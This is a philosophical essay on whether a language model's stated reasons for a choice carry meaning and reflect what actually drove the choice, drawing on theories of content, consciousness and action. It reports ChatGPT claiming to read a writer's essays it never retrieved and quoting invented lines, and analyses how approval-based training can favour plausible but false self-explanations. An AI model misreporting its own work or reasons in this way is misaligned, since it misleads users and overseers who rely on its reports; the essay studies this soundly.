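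This is a good objection to the idea that the model detects meaning, but a much weaker one to the idea that it inherits meaning. On a causal theory, two internally identical systems can refer to different things because they got their words from different people, so the English* model's outputs would have English* meanings. But this also means that a researcher who had only the weights could not tell which language the model's words belonged to.

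Lederman and Mahowald found that new names are a problem for their own view. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to rename a historical figure and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The description is plainly of Robespierre, but nobody had called him by this name before, so the model had no earlier reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the name could refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to.

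Stone and Stojnić reply that a human friend who meant to describe Paul Barras but misremembered the facts could write much the same text. They think the text would still be about Robespierre, because the description fits him.

A self-report can contain new terms as well as old words like "safer". A model might write that it chose A "because my harm index favoured it". If no one has ever used "harm index" for anything inside the model, earlier speakers can't have given the phrase a referent. If Stone and Stojnić are right, we have to check whether anything in the situation fits the description. A quantity in the network that rises with expected harm might fit. If nothing does, the model has cited something that doesn't exist.

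### What inherited meaning settles

In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. She published the conversation, which Stone and Stojnić discuss. When Guinzburg asked how ChatGPT would know which essays were strongest, it replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would. It then praised an essay it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it said it was reading every word and quoted lines she had never written. It later said it had failed to mention certain details "because I never saw them", but still falsely implied that it had read other essays.

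We can call ChatGPT's description of its own reading false only if its sentences meant something, and this is one of Stone and Stojnić's main reasons for saying that the sentences had meaning. But they explicitly leave aside whether a chatbot itself means what its sentences mean, and Koch limits his argument to what the words refer to. Green's Swahili sentence, for example, can be true even though he has no belief about a dog.

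Inherited meaning sets a strict standard for a self-report. If a model's "I chose A because it is safer" means what it would mean from a person, it cites a motivating reason, so a good justification for choosing A isn't enough to make it true. If the model has no attitudes to act on, the report is false or its "I" refers to no one. The history of the words determines what would have to be true of the model for the report to be true, but not whether the model meets that condition.

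### Information and use

A network's internal states can't inherit a public meaning, because no community uses them to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask what could make such a state be about the world, and draw on theories philosophers developed for brains. Most of these theories start with information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, and cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges activate them.

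Take a state in a language model that is active in 90% of the prompts where A is the safer of two drugs and in 20% of those where it isn't. If A is safer half the time, then the probability that A is safer, given that the state is active, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

So the state carries information about safety, though not perfectly. It does so through a long causal chain in which a drug harms some patients, doctors report it, people write about the reports, the writing changes the network's weights during training, and the weights determine when the state is active. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a long chain is not a problem unique to text. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained on those recordings would encode far more about the structure of the world than a language model does, but it too would learn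 only from what people had already encountered.

Evidence from older models suggests that text alone can convey this kind of information. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments from 2021 in which researchers could predict the coordinates of cities better than chance from language models' representations of them. In a 2022 study, researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colour words, and it did well at supplying the codes for other colours.

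Causes also deal with one of the problems for rational fit, which is that an interpreter can swap drugs A and B throughout and preserve the truth value of every sentence. If trials of drug A, but not of drug B, led to the writing that shaped a state, then the state carries information about A.

Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, so carrying information isn't enough for content. Many theorists therefore add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries. If a model has a state that tracks drug safety but nothing it writes ever depends on that state, a researcher can learn about drugs from the state, but it represents nothing for the model.

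### Fly or bee

Neither condition explains how a state could be wrong. A frog has a visual state that makes it snap at passing flies, but a bee can set off the same state. If the state represents whatever sets it off, it represents "fly or bee", and a frog that swallows a bee has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error becomes another alternative in the content.

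The state in the drug example has the same problem. It was active in 20% of cases where A was not safer. Suppose that whenever this happened, the prompt contained advertising that praised A. We would like to say that the advertising misled the model, but we could also say that the state represents "safer or well advertised", in which case it was right every time.

The usual solution is to look at the state's function. The frog's visual system evolved because it helped frogs catch food. Detecting flies contributed to that, while detecting stinging bees didn't, so the system's function is to detect flies, and it misrepresents when it responds to a bee. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that learning can give states functions in the same way. If training preserved the model's state because it tracked safety, then the state represents safety, and it was wrong in the advertising cases.

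Even this may leave more than one candidate for the content. Every fly that nourished a frog was also something small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan takes the frog's state to be about food, whereas Karen Neander takes it to be about small, dark, moving things. Similarly, if every safety row in a model's training data matched the actual harm to patients, tracking the row would have succeeded on exactly the same occasions as tracking the harm. Whether the row mattered only as a sign of harm depends on what the training rewarded. If it rewarded reading tables correctly, the system would have been just as successful with tables about bottles.

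### What prediction and approval select for

Pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next token. Patrick Butlin argues in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023) that systems which perform only linguistic tasks can't represent the concrete objects and properties that language describes. He considers chatbots better candidates because they may perform tasks that concern the world outside language.

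His doubt is reasonable. Suppose a fraudulent trial falsely claims that A is safer, and many articles repeat the claim. A network whose outputs match the articles will predict the next one better than a network whose outputs match the truth. Pretraining therefore seems to select for networks that track what people write about safety, and that track safety itself only so far as people write accurately. On this view, a base model that continues an article with the false claim has made no mistake by the standard its pretraining set.

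Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can change the standard. When developers reward a model according to human judgments of its answers, the training can favour answers that are right about the world, and so give the states behind those answers the function of tracking the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim especially for models trained with human feedback, but *Meaning and understanding in large language models* reports that they allow that some models could achieve the same thing in limited domains without it.

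Hofweber and colleagues' worry that annotators reward what merely looks true applies here too. But the state needn't represent approval. The frog's state evolved because it led to nourishment, and we don't conclude that it represents nourishment in general, or survival. What matters is what a state had to track to earn approval. On questions about drugs, a model earns approval largely by being right about drugs if annotators look up the clinical trials, but by sounding right if they go by tone.

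For self-reports, the answer looks worse, because annotators can't look up what drove a choice. Suppose safety drives a model's choice of A in half of all cases, and the order of the options drives it in the other half. Annotators who can't tell the difference approve "because it is safer" 80% of the time and "because it came first" 20% of the time. A model that always says "safer" then earns an average of 0.8. One that always gives the true cause earns

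0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Training will favour the model that always says "safer". If someone finds out what produced the choice in a fraction *q* of cases, and gives 1 for the true cause and 0 for anything else, the first model averages 0.8 − 0.3*q* and the second averages 0.5 + 0.5*q*. With these invented figures, the accurate model scores higher only if *q* is above 0.375. Establishing the true cause that often would take something like the experiments that trace reports to their causes.

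Training can favor accurate reasons even if developers don't check causes directly. Suppose a model recommends A on the grounds that it is safer, and the user then says that the safety row is only about bottles. If the model still recommends A, its stated reason looks bad, and an annotator who sees the whole conversation may give the model a lower rating. This would happen less often to a model whose reasons come from the same states as its choices. The size of the effect depends on how often the training data contain follow-ups that could expose a false reason.

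The state behind "because it is safer" could have several functions, and each would give it a different standard of correctness. Suppose option A is safer, but the model chose it because it came first.

| What training preserved the state for | What the state is about | Is the state correct here? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking what produced the choice | The model's own process | No |
| Finding a good justification for the choice | What favours A | Yes |
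| Finding a reason that annotators will approve | Annotators' approval | Yes, if they would approve |
| Predicting what people write after such a choice | Human writing | Yes, if people usually write this |

The sentence itself is false in every row, since it has the public meaning that people gave it. In all but the first row, a false report doesn't count as a malfunction, because the state behind it did what training had preserved it to do. Similarly, a press officer whose job is to find the best argument for someone else's decision can do that job perfectly without learning why they made it, but she will mislead people if she presents her argument as their reason.

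Some researchers would rather not rely on history. On an older account from Robert Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to what the whole system can do now. This suits people who study a network's parts to explain how it performs a present task, and it can assign a function even when no one has kept records of the training. But it makes function depend on which ability we choose to explain. If we want to explain how a chatbot satisfies its users, the state's function is to produce acceptable reasons. The state has the function of helping a doctor check a recommendation only if it does help her, and it doesn't if the model would have cited safety anyway.

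### Looking for content inside a network

Researchers usually can't reconstruct why training preserved a particular state, so they examine what the state does. The tests for belief mentioned in the previous section match four standards that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use. A state should meet each standard to some degree before anyone calls it a belief.

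Accuracy is close to the information condition, and use is close to the use condition. Coherence comes from the theories of rational fit. None of the four is about selected function.

The early probes that failed on negated sentences show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can succeed by detecting whether their words usually go together. But "penicillin" and "antibiotic" also go together in the false sentence "Penicillin is not an antibiotic," so a probe that responds to the association will classify it as true. In effect, the researchers had their own disjunction problem, because truth and association coincided in their training examples and nothing favored detecting one over the other.

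Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this by building negation into the search. They looked for a direction in the activations of pre-2025 models that would assign a probability *p* to a sentence and *r* to its negation while keeping this quantity small:

(p − (1 − r))² + min(p, r)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities close to 0.5. If a probe gives 0.9 to "A is safer" and 0.1 to its negation, the total penalty is 0.01. If it gives 0.8 and 0.4, the total is 0.20. The formula needs no labels showing which sentences are true. But it can't rule out that the probe tracks expert opinion, the rival to truth mentioned in the previous section, because a settled expert view also reverses when a sentence is negated. A state that tracked expert opinion could also be accurate on most topics, uniform across them, and in constant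 use. It might therefore meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being about safety.

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hannes Leitgeb and Levin Hornischer calculate how strongly each neuron's activity counts for or against various propositions, such as that an image shows the digit 2 or that a text expresses a negative sentiment. They do this instead of asking whether a state *is* a belief that A is safer. A single neuron can count in favor of several propositions to different degrees, which suits neural networks because one neuron often responds to largely unrelated things. They also report that intervening on neurons in light of these calculations changed the networks' outputs as expected.

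The state discussed earlier was active in 90% of prompts where A was safer and 20% of those where it wasn't, so its activity multiplies the odds that A is safer by 4.5, which is fairly strong evidence. If the safety row was correct in every prompt, the activity is equally strong evidence that A has the higher entry in that row. Researchers can separate the two propositions only by adding prompts in which the row is misleading, and they have to think of the rival proposition before they can test it.

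"Reason" here also means something different from what it means in a self-report. A neuron's activity is a reason for a proposition in the sense that a ringing smoke alarm is a reason to think there is a fire. The alarm gives us a reason to leave the building, but it doesn't act on a reason itself. Likewise, a model can contain a state that is strong evidence that A is safe, yet choose A because it came first.

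## Whether determinate content requires consciousness

Rational fit and causal history both seem to leave some rival contents standing, yet most of us feel sure what we mean by "safer". Some philosophers think the other theories have left out conscious experience. On their view, a thought is about one thing rather than another because of what it is like to think it. They call this kind of aboutness phenomenal intentionality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) surveys the main theories of it. Applied to AI, their argument would go like this:

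1. Our thoughts have determinate content.
2. Physical, functional and rational facts are not enough to fix that content.
3. Conscious experience fixes it, and nothing else could.
4. So a system without experience has no determinate content of its own. At most it has indeterminate content, or content derived from conscious beings.

The argument requires that nothing except experience could fix content, since otherwise a machine might have another way to fix it. Many defenders claim only that all *actual* aboutness depends on experience, and allow that other kinds are possible. Their evidence also comes almost entirely from human thought, so applying their conclusion to chatbots takes a further step. Masi (2026) takes that step in *No Consciousness?*, arguing that there is no meaning without consciousness.

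### How much experience has to do

John Searle started from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. A doctor can think of a drug as "drug A" without thinking of it as "the drug listed first", even if it is both. Searle argued that only consciousness could settle which way someone was thinking of a thing, and concluded that an unconscious belief has content only because it disposes us to have conscious thoughts. On his view, your belief that grass is green has content while you are asleep because you could think it consciously when you woke up. Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle had tacitly built consciousness into his notion of a way of thinking. If a model stops recommending drug A when we reorder the list, that seems to show, without any appeal to consciousness, that it was treating A as the first drug listed.

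Terence Horgan and John Tienson imagined two creatures with the same experiences throughout their lives. They argued that these creatures must share the contents of their perceptions, therefore their beliefs about what they perceive, and therefore many of their other beliefs. Horgan and George Graham, partly in work with Tienson, applied this idea to Quine's problem. They said that what it is like to think "Lo, a rabbit" differs from what it is like to think about undetached rabbit parts, and that this difference makes it determinate which of the two you are thinking about.

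Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, holds that thinking is its own kind of experience and that thought contents are varieties of it, much as red and green are varieties of colour. He has also argued from self-knowledge that each thought must have its own distinctive feel, because otherwise we couldn't usually tell what we are thinking without inferring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denies that a belief has any content while we aren't thinking it.

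Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, agrees that consciousness comes first but doesn't believe in special experiences of thinking. On his view, only sensory experiences have built-in content, and that content is limited to simple features such as colours, shapes and movement. These experiences help determine what it is rational for someone to believe, and the best interpretation, in roughly Lewis's sense, assigns beliefs accordingly. Language makes more sophisticated beliefs possible. Their contents depend on how people use words and on which properties are natural, so some can be more determinate than others. Pautz thinks the content of "68 plus 57 equals 125" is precise, while that of "democracy is in trouble" is quite indeterminate.

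### Is there an experience of thinking?

The usual evidence comes from pairs of cases in which the sounds are the same but the understanding differs. Galen Strawson compares a French speaker with someone who knows only English, both listening to the news in French. They hear the same broadcast, but their experiences differ. Horgan and Tienson's example is the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They say the two readings feel different, even if you hear the same words in your head.

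Sceptics reply that the difference may lie in what we imagine. You might picture a long drive on one reading and an occupied spare room on the other. Alvin Goldman tried to answer this with the experience of having a word on the tip of your tongue, when you seem to be aware of its meaning but not of any sound. Eric Lormand replied that this is more like hearing a silence, together with a feeling of effort. Robert Wilson tried thinking that George Bush was President and noticed images of a speech on CNN. When he had the same thought again after wandering around the room, he noticed nothing "distinctly Bush-like". Some defenders can accept this result because they allow the same content to come with different feels.

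Even if there is an experience of thinking, it may not be specific enough to determine exactly what a thought means. Pautz imagines reading a series of mathematical sentences that starts with "2 is greater than 1" and gradually moves on to huge numbers and obscure functions. You understand them all, in the sense that you could explain each one if asked. But with the later ones, you would surely have had the same experience if a symbol had meant something slightly different. If experience determined the exact meaning of the early sentences, it should stop doing so at some point in the series, but Pautz finds no plausible point.

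He suggests that we understandably mistake information we can easily recall for information that was already in the experience. When you walk into a room full of friends, for example, they look familiar, and you can easily recall who each of them is. We may make the same mistake with familiar words, assuming that the meaning of "safer" was present when we read it because we can quickly explain it. In *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, Bailey and Richards (2013) also doubt that experience determines the content of any thought that isn't about what we perceive. I suspect that few doctors would notice anything in their experience that distinguished "safer" from a bent concept that differs from it only for patients aged 150.

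### Does an experience tell plus from quus?

Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a special experience, and compared such experiences to raw feelings. If you had a particular headache whenever you thought "plus", you couldn't work out from the headache what to answer when asked for 68 + 57. Defenders of the idea reply that an experience of thinking, unlike a bare feeling, has its content built in, just as an experience of a red cube presents something as red. Strawson asks how experience could make content determinate and answers, "It just can" (quoted in Pautz, *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*).

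Pautz thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive options. They could say that the experience of thinking "plus" is just a functional state, such as a complicated set of dispositions. But then functional facts fix content after all, which defenders had denied. Or they could say that the experience is something beyond the functional facts. Then there must be laws with no deeper explanation that connect particular brain states to plus-experiences rather than quus-experiences, and similar laws for every other content we can think.

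The second option answers Kripke's question about what makes it true that you mean plus, but it makes it hard to see how you could know that you do. Suppose that, just once, you had a quus-experience instead, and it made no difference to anything you said, did or imagined. Pautz asks how you could be sure that this isn't happening now.

Pautz's example of Charlie shows the same problem more clearly. Charlie has the experience that supposedly amounts to thinking there is a picture on the wall behind him. But the words "there is a clock on the wall" run through his head, he is ready to imagine a clock, and he turns round when someone asks the time. Pautz says, plausibly, that Charlie doesn't think there is a picture there. Philip Goff accepts that strange hidden thoughts like this are possible. Charles Siewert and Michelle Montague instead hold that no one can have a thought without the abilities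 that normally go with it. Their view seems more sensible, but they haven't explained why an experience distinct from those abilities should need them.

The argument also commits its defenders to a claim many philosophers will reject, that physical facts don't fix our experiences. If they did, and our experiences fix the content of our thoughts, then physical facts would fix that content too, which the argument denies. Graham, Horgan and Tienson concede that their position might amount to dualism. Anyone who thinks consciousness is physical should conclude that some physical facts do fix content, even if nobody has worked out which ones.

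Pautz also points out that the defenders haven't shown that every physical account fails, and that there is another alternative, Franz Brentano's view that aboutness can't be reduced to anything else. If Brentano was right, content could be determinate without any special experience of thinking. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, is more sympathetic to phenomenal intentionality but calls earlier claims that it solves the problem "largely programmatic". His examples involve attention and the way we group what we see, so they bear much more directly on perception than on words like "safer".

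### Unconscious reasons

People often seem to act on reasons they aren't conscious of. For example, a man might say he isn't sexist, and have no consciously sexist thoughts, but keep rejecting better-qualified women. It is natural to say that an unconscious sexist belief is part of his real reason for rejecting them. On Searle's view, however, he has that belief only if he is disposed to think it consciously, and he apparently isn't. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* raises the broader objection that much of our intentionality is unconscious, so consciousness can't explain intentionality in general.

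Defenders can deny that such states really have content, or say that they derive it from conscious ones. Brian Loar took the second approach to thoughts whose own feel is too thin to fix their content, holding that they get it through their connections to other states, and ultimately to experiences. His account wouldn't give content to the states of a system with no experiences, but Uriah Kriegel's might. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Kriegel's view is that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows everything about the world except the derived contents in question. The interpreter has to be conscious, but doesn't have to exist. So a model without experience could believe that A is safer, with the belief's content derived from the thoughts of a merely possible interpreter.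 But even an ideal interpreter might be unable to choose between harm to patients and the safety row as what the belief is about.

### Could we be wrong about our own thoughts?

Horgan and Graham say it is "just obvious" that our thoughts generally have determinate content, but Quine didn't find it obvious. Pautz asks us to imagine a community exactly like ours, with the same brains and sensory experiences, except that its members have no special experiences of thinking. They would say that their thoughts were obviously determinate, as confidently as Horgan and Graham do. Horgan and Graham's own theory implies that the members of this community would be wrong. So our confidence that our thoughts are determinate isn't very strong evidence that they are. Pitt, who relies heavily on introspection, agrees that introspection can be mistaken, because a judgment about an experience is distinct from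 the experience.

If we *are* wrong about this, the argument fails at its first step, but that wouldn't show that language models' reasons have determinate content. The doctor's own thought that A is safer would be indeterminate too, so indeterminacy would not be a special defect of the model's reasons.

### Copying hieroglyphs

On functional accounts, experience adds nothing to content. If a state responds to evidence of harm and leads to the right conclusions and choices, it can be about safety even if being in that state involves no experience. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) separates the structure of meaning from conscious access to it and argues that understanding doesn't have to involve experience.

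Defenders of phenomenal intentionality often appeal to a brain in a vat that a computer stimulates to have the same experiences as a woman on a beach. The brain seems to believe, falsely, that it is on a beach, although it has never had contact with one. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau shares the intuition that the brain is mistaken about something but doubts that phenomenal intentionality is the right explanation.

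Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious model might not mean anything. He imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they mean nothing to the copier, even though an Egyptologist can read them. Krzanowski distinguishes being directed at a goal, such as drawing a particular sign, from having states that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself, and argues that a system could have consciousness and goals without having such states.

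This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a conscious model would automatically understand its own words. It is less effective against Pitt, who would say the copier has the wrong experience. The copier is much like Strawson's English speaker listening to the French news, a case Strawson used to argue that there is an experience of understanding.

Krzanowski also claims that current models have no commitment to the truth of what they write, because their training only optimises probabilities. This argument is weaker, since we can't learn everything about the states that training produces from the training objective alone. He accepts that such commitment could in principle emerge from a sufficiently complex functional organisation, but doesn't think current models have the mechanisms for it.

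### What this means for a model's reason

Suppose a model that has no experience chooses A and writes "because it is safer". The sentence still has the public meaning it inherited from human speakers. But if Searle or Pitt is right, no state of the model has that content, so the model can't have chosen A for that reason. On Pautz's theory, the model would have no experiences for an interpreter to use in fixing the content of its other states. On a functional account, the model could still believe that A is safer.

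This disagreement may matter less to a doctor than it seems. Several defenders of phenomenal intentionality stress that unconscious states can track things in the world and affect behaviour, and that it can be useful to treat them *as if* they represented something. If the model would stop recommending A when given evidence that A caused more strokes, the doctor can rely on that whether or not the model has a real belief about strokes.

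Now suppose the model has experiences, but they have nothing to do with its words. Perhaps every long prompt gives it the same dull feeling, whether the prompt is about drugs or football. That feeling might matter morally. But it wouldn't help determine what the model meant by "safer", and the model would be in the same position as the person copying hieroglyphs.

Finally, suppose the model has the sort of experience that Horgan and Pitt describe, and consciously thinks that A is safer. On their view, this thought has determinate content. But the model might have chosen A because A came first, and only afterwards thought that A was safer. Its report would then express a genuine thought about safety but be false about why it chose A.

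### Asking the model

Suppose we ask a model which of these situations it is in, and it replies, "I consciously understood that A was safer." To accept this as testimony, we have to assume that the model means what it says. But if only conscious experience can give a model's states content, we are already assuming that the model is conscious, so its report can't establish that it is.

We could instead treat the report as a symptom, as we might treat a rash, without assuming that the model means anything by it. But a symptom is informative only if it is more likely when the condition is present. Suppose we start out 20% confident that a model is conscious, and it would write that sentence 90% of the time either way, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. Then the probability that it is conscious, given the report, is

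(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2,

which is where we started. If a model that wasn't conscious would write it only 30% of the time, the answer would rise to about 0.43. But to find out which of these figures was right, we would need some other way to tell which models were conscious.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss evidence that doesn't depend on what models say about themselves. On their theory, a conscious machine needs a "global workspace", which makes selected information available for flexible use throughout the system and lets the system monitor itself. They think research by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that something like a workspace emerged in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training, without anyone designing it.

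But this is evidence of experience only if their theory of consciousness is correct. It also wouldn't satisfy someone who accepts the argument from determinacy. A workspace might make information about A's safety available to the rest of the model, but if functional facts can't determine whether a person means plus or quus, the existence of a workspace can't determine whether a model means *safer* or some quus-like alternative.

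## What separates a reason acted on from a reason merely cited

Even if we knew what a model's states were about, and that one of them was a belief that drug A is safer, we still wouldn't know whether the model chose A for that reason. Philosophers have long faced the same problem in explaining human action.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that a reason for an action could not also be a cause of it. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Donald Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus in a 1963 article. On his account, someone's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards a certain kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. If a man wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help, these two attitudes rationalize his exercising, meaning that they show why it could appeal to him.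 But he might have both attitudes and exercise only because he likes the company at the gym.

So rational fit isn't enough to show that someone acted on a reason. Something else has to distinguish "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" from "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight". Davidson thought the only promising candidate was ordinary causation. On this view, the man exercises to lose weight if his desire to lose weight, together with his belief that exercise will help, causes him to exercise.

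One objection to treating reasons as causes was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want to lose weight will exercise. Davidson replied that we can see a rock break a window without knowing any law for predicting which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may use quite different concepts. Likewise, the laws that cover a model's choice might concern only voltages, and we could still find out that safety information led it to choose A without having a general law about models and safe drugs.

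Davidson also allowed that people can be wrong about their reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may sincerely cite the kinder motive despite having acted on the other.

### When the cause takes the wrong route

The right attitudes can also cause an action in the wrong way. In a later example from Davidson, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. They have not agreed on a general account of how attitudes must cause an action for someone to have acted on them.

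The same could happen in a model. Suppose it recognises that drug B is dangerous, and this switches it into a guarded style of answering in which it picks whichever drug is listed first. Drug A is listed first, so it picks A. If we delete the evidence against B, the model picks A less often, so the evidence made a difference. But if we keep the evidence and list B first, the model picks B, whereas a model that had chosen A for its safety would still pick A. Changing the order exposes this deviant chain, but it doesn't give us a definition that covers all deviant chains.

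Elizabeth Anscombe thought the search for the right causal link was hopeless. As Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, reconstructs her view, a reason is part of the action and not a separate event that sets it off. Someone who waves to get your attention understands her waving as a way of getting it, and that understanding helps to make the movement the action it is. Whatever causal link we discovered, Anscombe said, we could still ask whether she had acted for the sake of that end. If reasons and actions aren't separate things, there should be no chain between them to go wrong. (Singh notes an argument that a similar problem arises for this view too.)

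On Singh's reading, her position implies that people can't be mistaken about the reasons they act for. If a psychoanalyst persuades a man that he acted out of envy, then on this view the man has not discovered a reason he had all along. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

It is also hard to apply to a model that writes "A" first and a reason afterwards, because the understanding has to be part of the choice itself. In the earlier example of the cautious and the thrifty adviser, safety and price were equally good candidates for being part of the choice.

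In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser proposes that an agent acts for a reason when her taking something as a reason explains what she does. This doesn't require deliberation. Someone who sees thick clouds and picks up an umbrella out of habit can still take the clouds as a reason. But the proposal excludes subliminal influences, which may explain a choice, and might occasionally even make it look sensible, although the person didn't choose in light of them.

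### Taking one thing to support another

Paul Boghossian makes a similar demand on reasoning with his "Taking Condition", which Hlobil quotes in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. To infer a conclusion from premises, you must take the premises to support it, and you must draw the conclusion because you do.

A model could satisfy the first part without the second. It might treat A's lower death rate as support for recommending A, defend that step when a user challenges it, and reject a similar argument based on the colour of the tablets. It could do all this even if it picked A because A was listed first.

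Critics object to the first part. If taking is itself a belief that the death rates support choosing A, then the thinker seems to need another inference to get from this belief and the death rates to the conclusion. That inference would require another taking, and so on without end. Wright (2012) concludes, partly by comparing inference with rational action, that we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Boghossian himself later discussed quick, effortless inferences that seem to involve no taking state.

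The second part matters more for self-reports. We want to know whether the model chose A *because* safety supported it, but the Taking Condition uses "because" without explaining it.

### Stockings and swapped pictures

If you ask people how they remembered their mother's maiden name, they will probably say that it just came to them. But if you ask why they took a job or like a friend, they will answer fluently. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have no better access to the mental process behind the job or the friendship than to the one that produced the name.

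In their best-known experiments, they asked passers-by to judge the quality of clothes laid out in a row. One study used four different nightgowns and 378 people, and the other used four identical pairs of stockings and 52 people. According to the results quoted in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (Sandis, 2015), people tended to choose items on the right, and chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no, often with a worried look.

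Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. The knit of a stocking is a plausible cause of choosing it, but its place on the table isn't. On this view, when people explain a choice correctly, it is because the plausible cause happened to be the real one.

They also described a study in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those led to think they were free to refuse tended to change their minds. But when the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion.

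In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced an experiment in which they asked people which of two pictures they preferred, then secretly swapped the pictures. People often failed to notice, and explained why they had preferred the picture they had turned down seconds before. This effect is called choice blindness. Unlike the shoppers' explanations, theirs can't be correct accounts of the original choice, because they had chosen the other picture.

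Sandis denies that such experiments show that we are generally ignorant of our reasons. He thinks Nisbett and Wilson confused the consideration a shopper acted on with the explanation of why she accepted it. Perhaps the right-hand stockings seemed smoother to her because of their position. If so, her reason for choosing them was that they were smoother. This was false, but she acted on it, and the stockings' position explains why she believed it. Sandis says her reason was "nested" in a psychological fact she didn't know about.

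A marketing study from the 1950s, which Sandis also discusses, illustrates this better. Researchers gave housewives the same detergent in three boxes of different colours to try for a few weeks. The women complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the blue box left clothes dirty, and they praised the third. If one of them then bought the third because she thought it washed better, it would be misleading to say that her real reason was the colour of the box, because the colour gave her a false belief and she acted on that belief.

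Under Sandis's proposed counterfactual test, a stated reason is idle if the person would have made the same choice whatever she took her reason to be. He is confident that most everyday reasons pass. The stocking results don't show whether the shoppers' reasons would have passed. The experimenters could have tested this by telling people in advance that all four pairs were identical and seeing whether they still favoured the one on the right.

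On choice blindness, Sandis accepts that people make up reasons, but suggests that they may have had no reason for their original preference and assumed they must have had one. This protects the claim that we know our reasons when we have them. But if people can't tell whether they have a reason, their fluent explanations are much less useful as evidence.

Emma Borg defends the ordinary view that adults generally do what they do for the reasons they have. She told Mölder (2025), in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, that a mental shortcut can be a rule of thumb that uses limited evidence, and that following such a rule may be rational. Nisbett and Wilson speculated that shoppers favoured the items they saw last. If a shopper looked at stockings from left to right and settled on the last pair because nothing had clearly beaten it, Borg could say that the shopper was responding to reasons.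 But the shopper would still have been wrong to say that she chose the pair for its knit.

More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical interpretations of the stocking study fail to identify what introspection is supposed to be about. If these critics are right, the study still shows that people can leave out something that strongly affected their choice, and deny it when asked, but it doesn't show that people are usually wrong about the considerations they act on.

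### Reports that create reasons

A made-up reason can become a real one. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct. The infant doesn't believe that heights are dangerous, but it could work out what belief would have made sense of pulling back, and then adopt that belief. The explanation, which Cushman calls a "useful fiction", doesn't accurately describe why the infant pulled back, but the belief is true and will be useful next time.

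Adults also change their attitudes to fit their choices. In one experiment Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more, and those who thought they had chosen Thailand showed the opposite change.

Cushman thinks this tendency is useful on average because instincts, habits and social norms contain information about what is good for us. That part of his argument doesn't easily apply to a model that picks whichever drug is listed first. Fear of heights reflects a long history of falls, but a preference for the first item on a list contains no information about medicine unless people usually list the better drug first. If such a model concludes that A must be safer because it chose A, it will often be wrong.

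The model could instead start to act on the concern for safety that it reports. Suppose it picks A because of the order, writes "because it is safer", and then has to choose between drugs C and D in the same conversation. Its earlier sentence is now part of the input, so we can rerun the second choice many times with that sentence and many times with "because it is cheaper" instead. If the model picks the safer drug in 85% of the runs that mention safety and 40% of the runs that mention cost, the stated reason affects its later choice.

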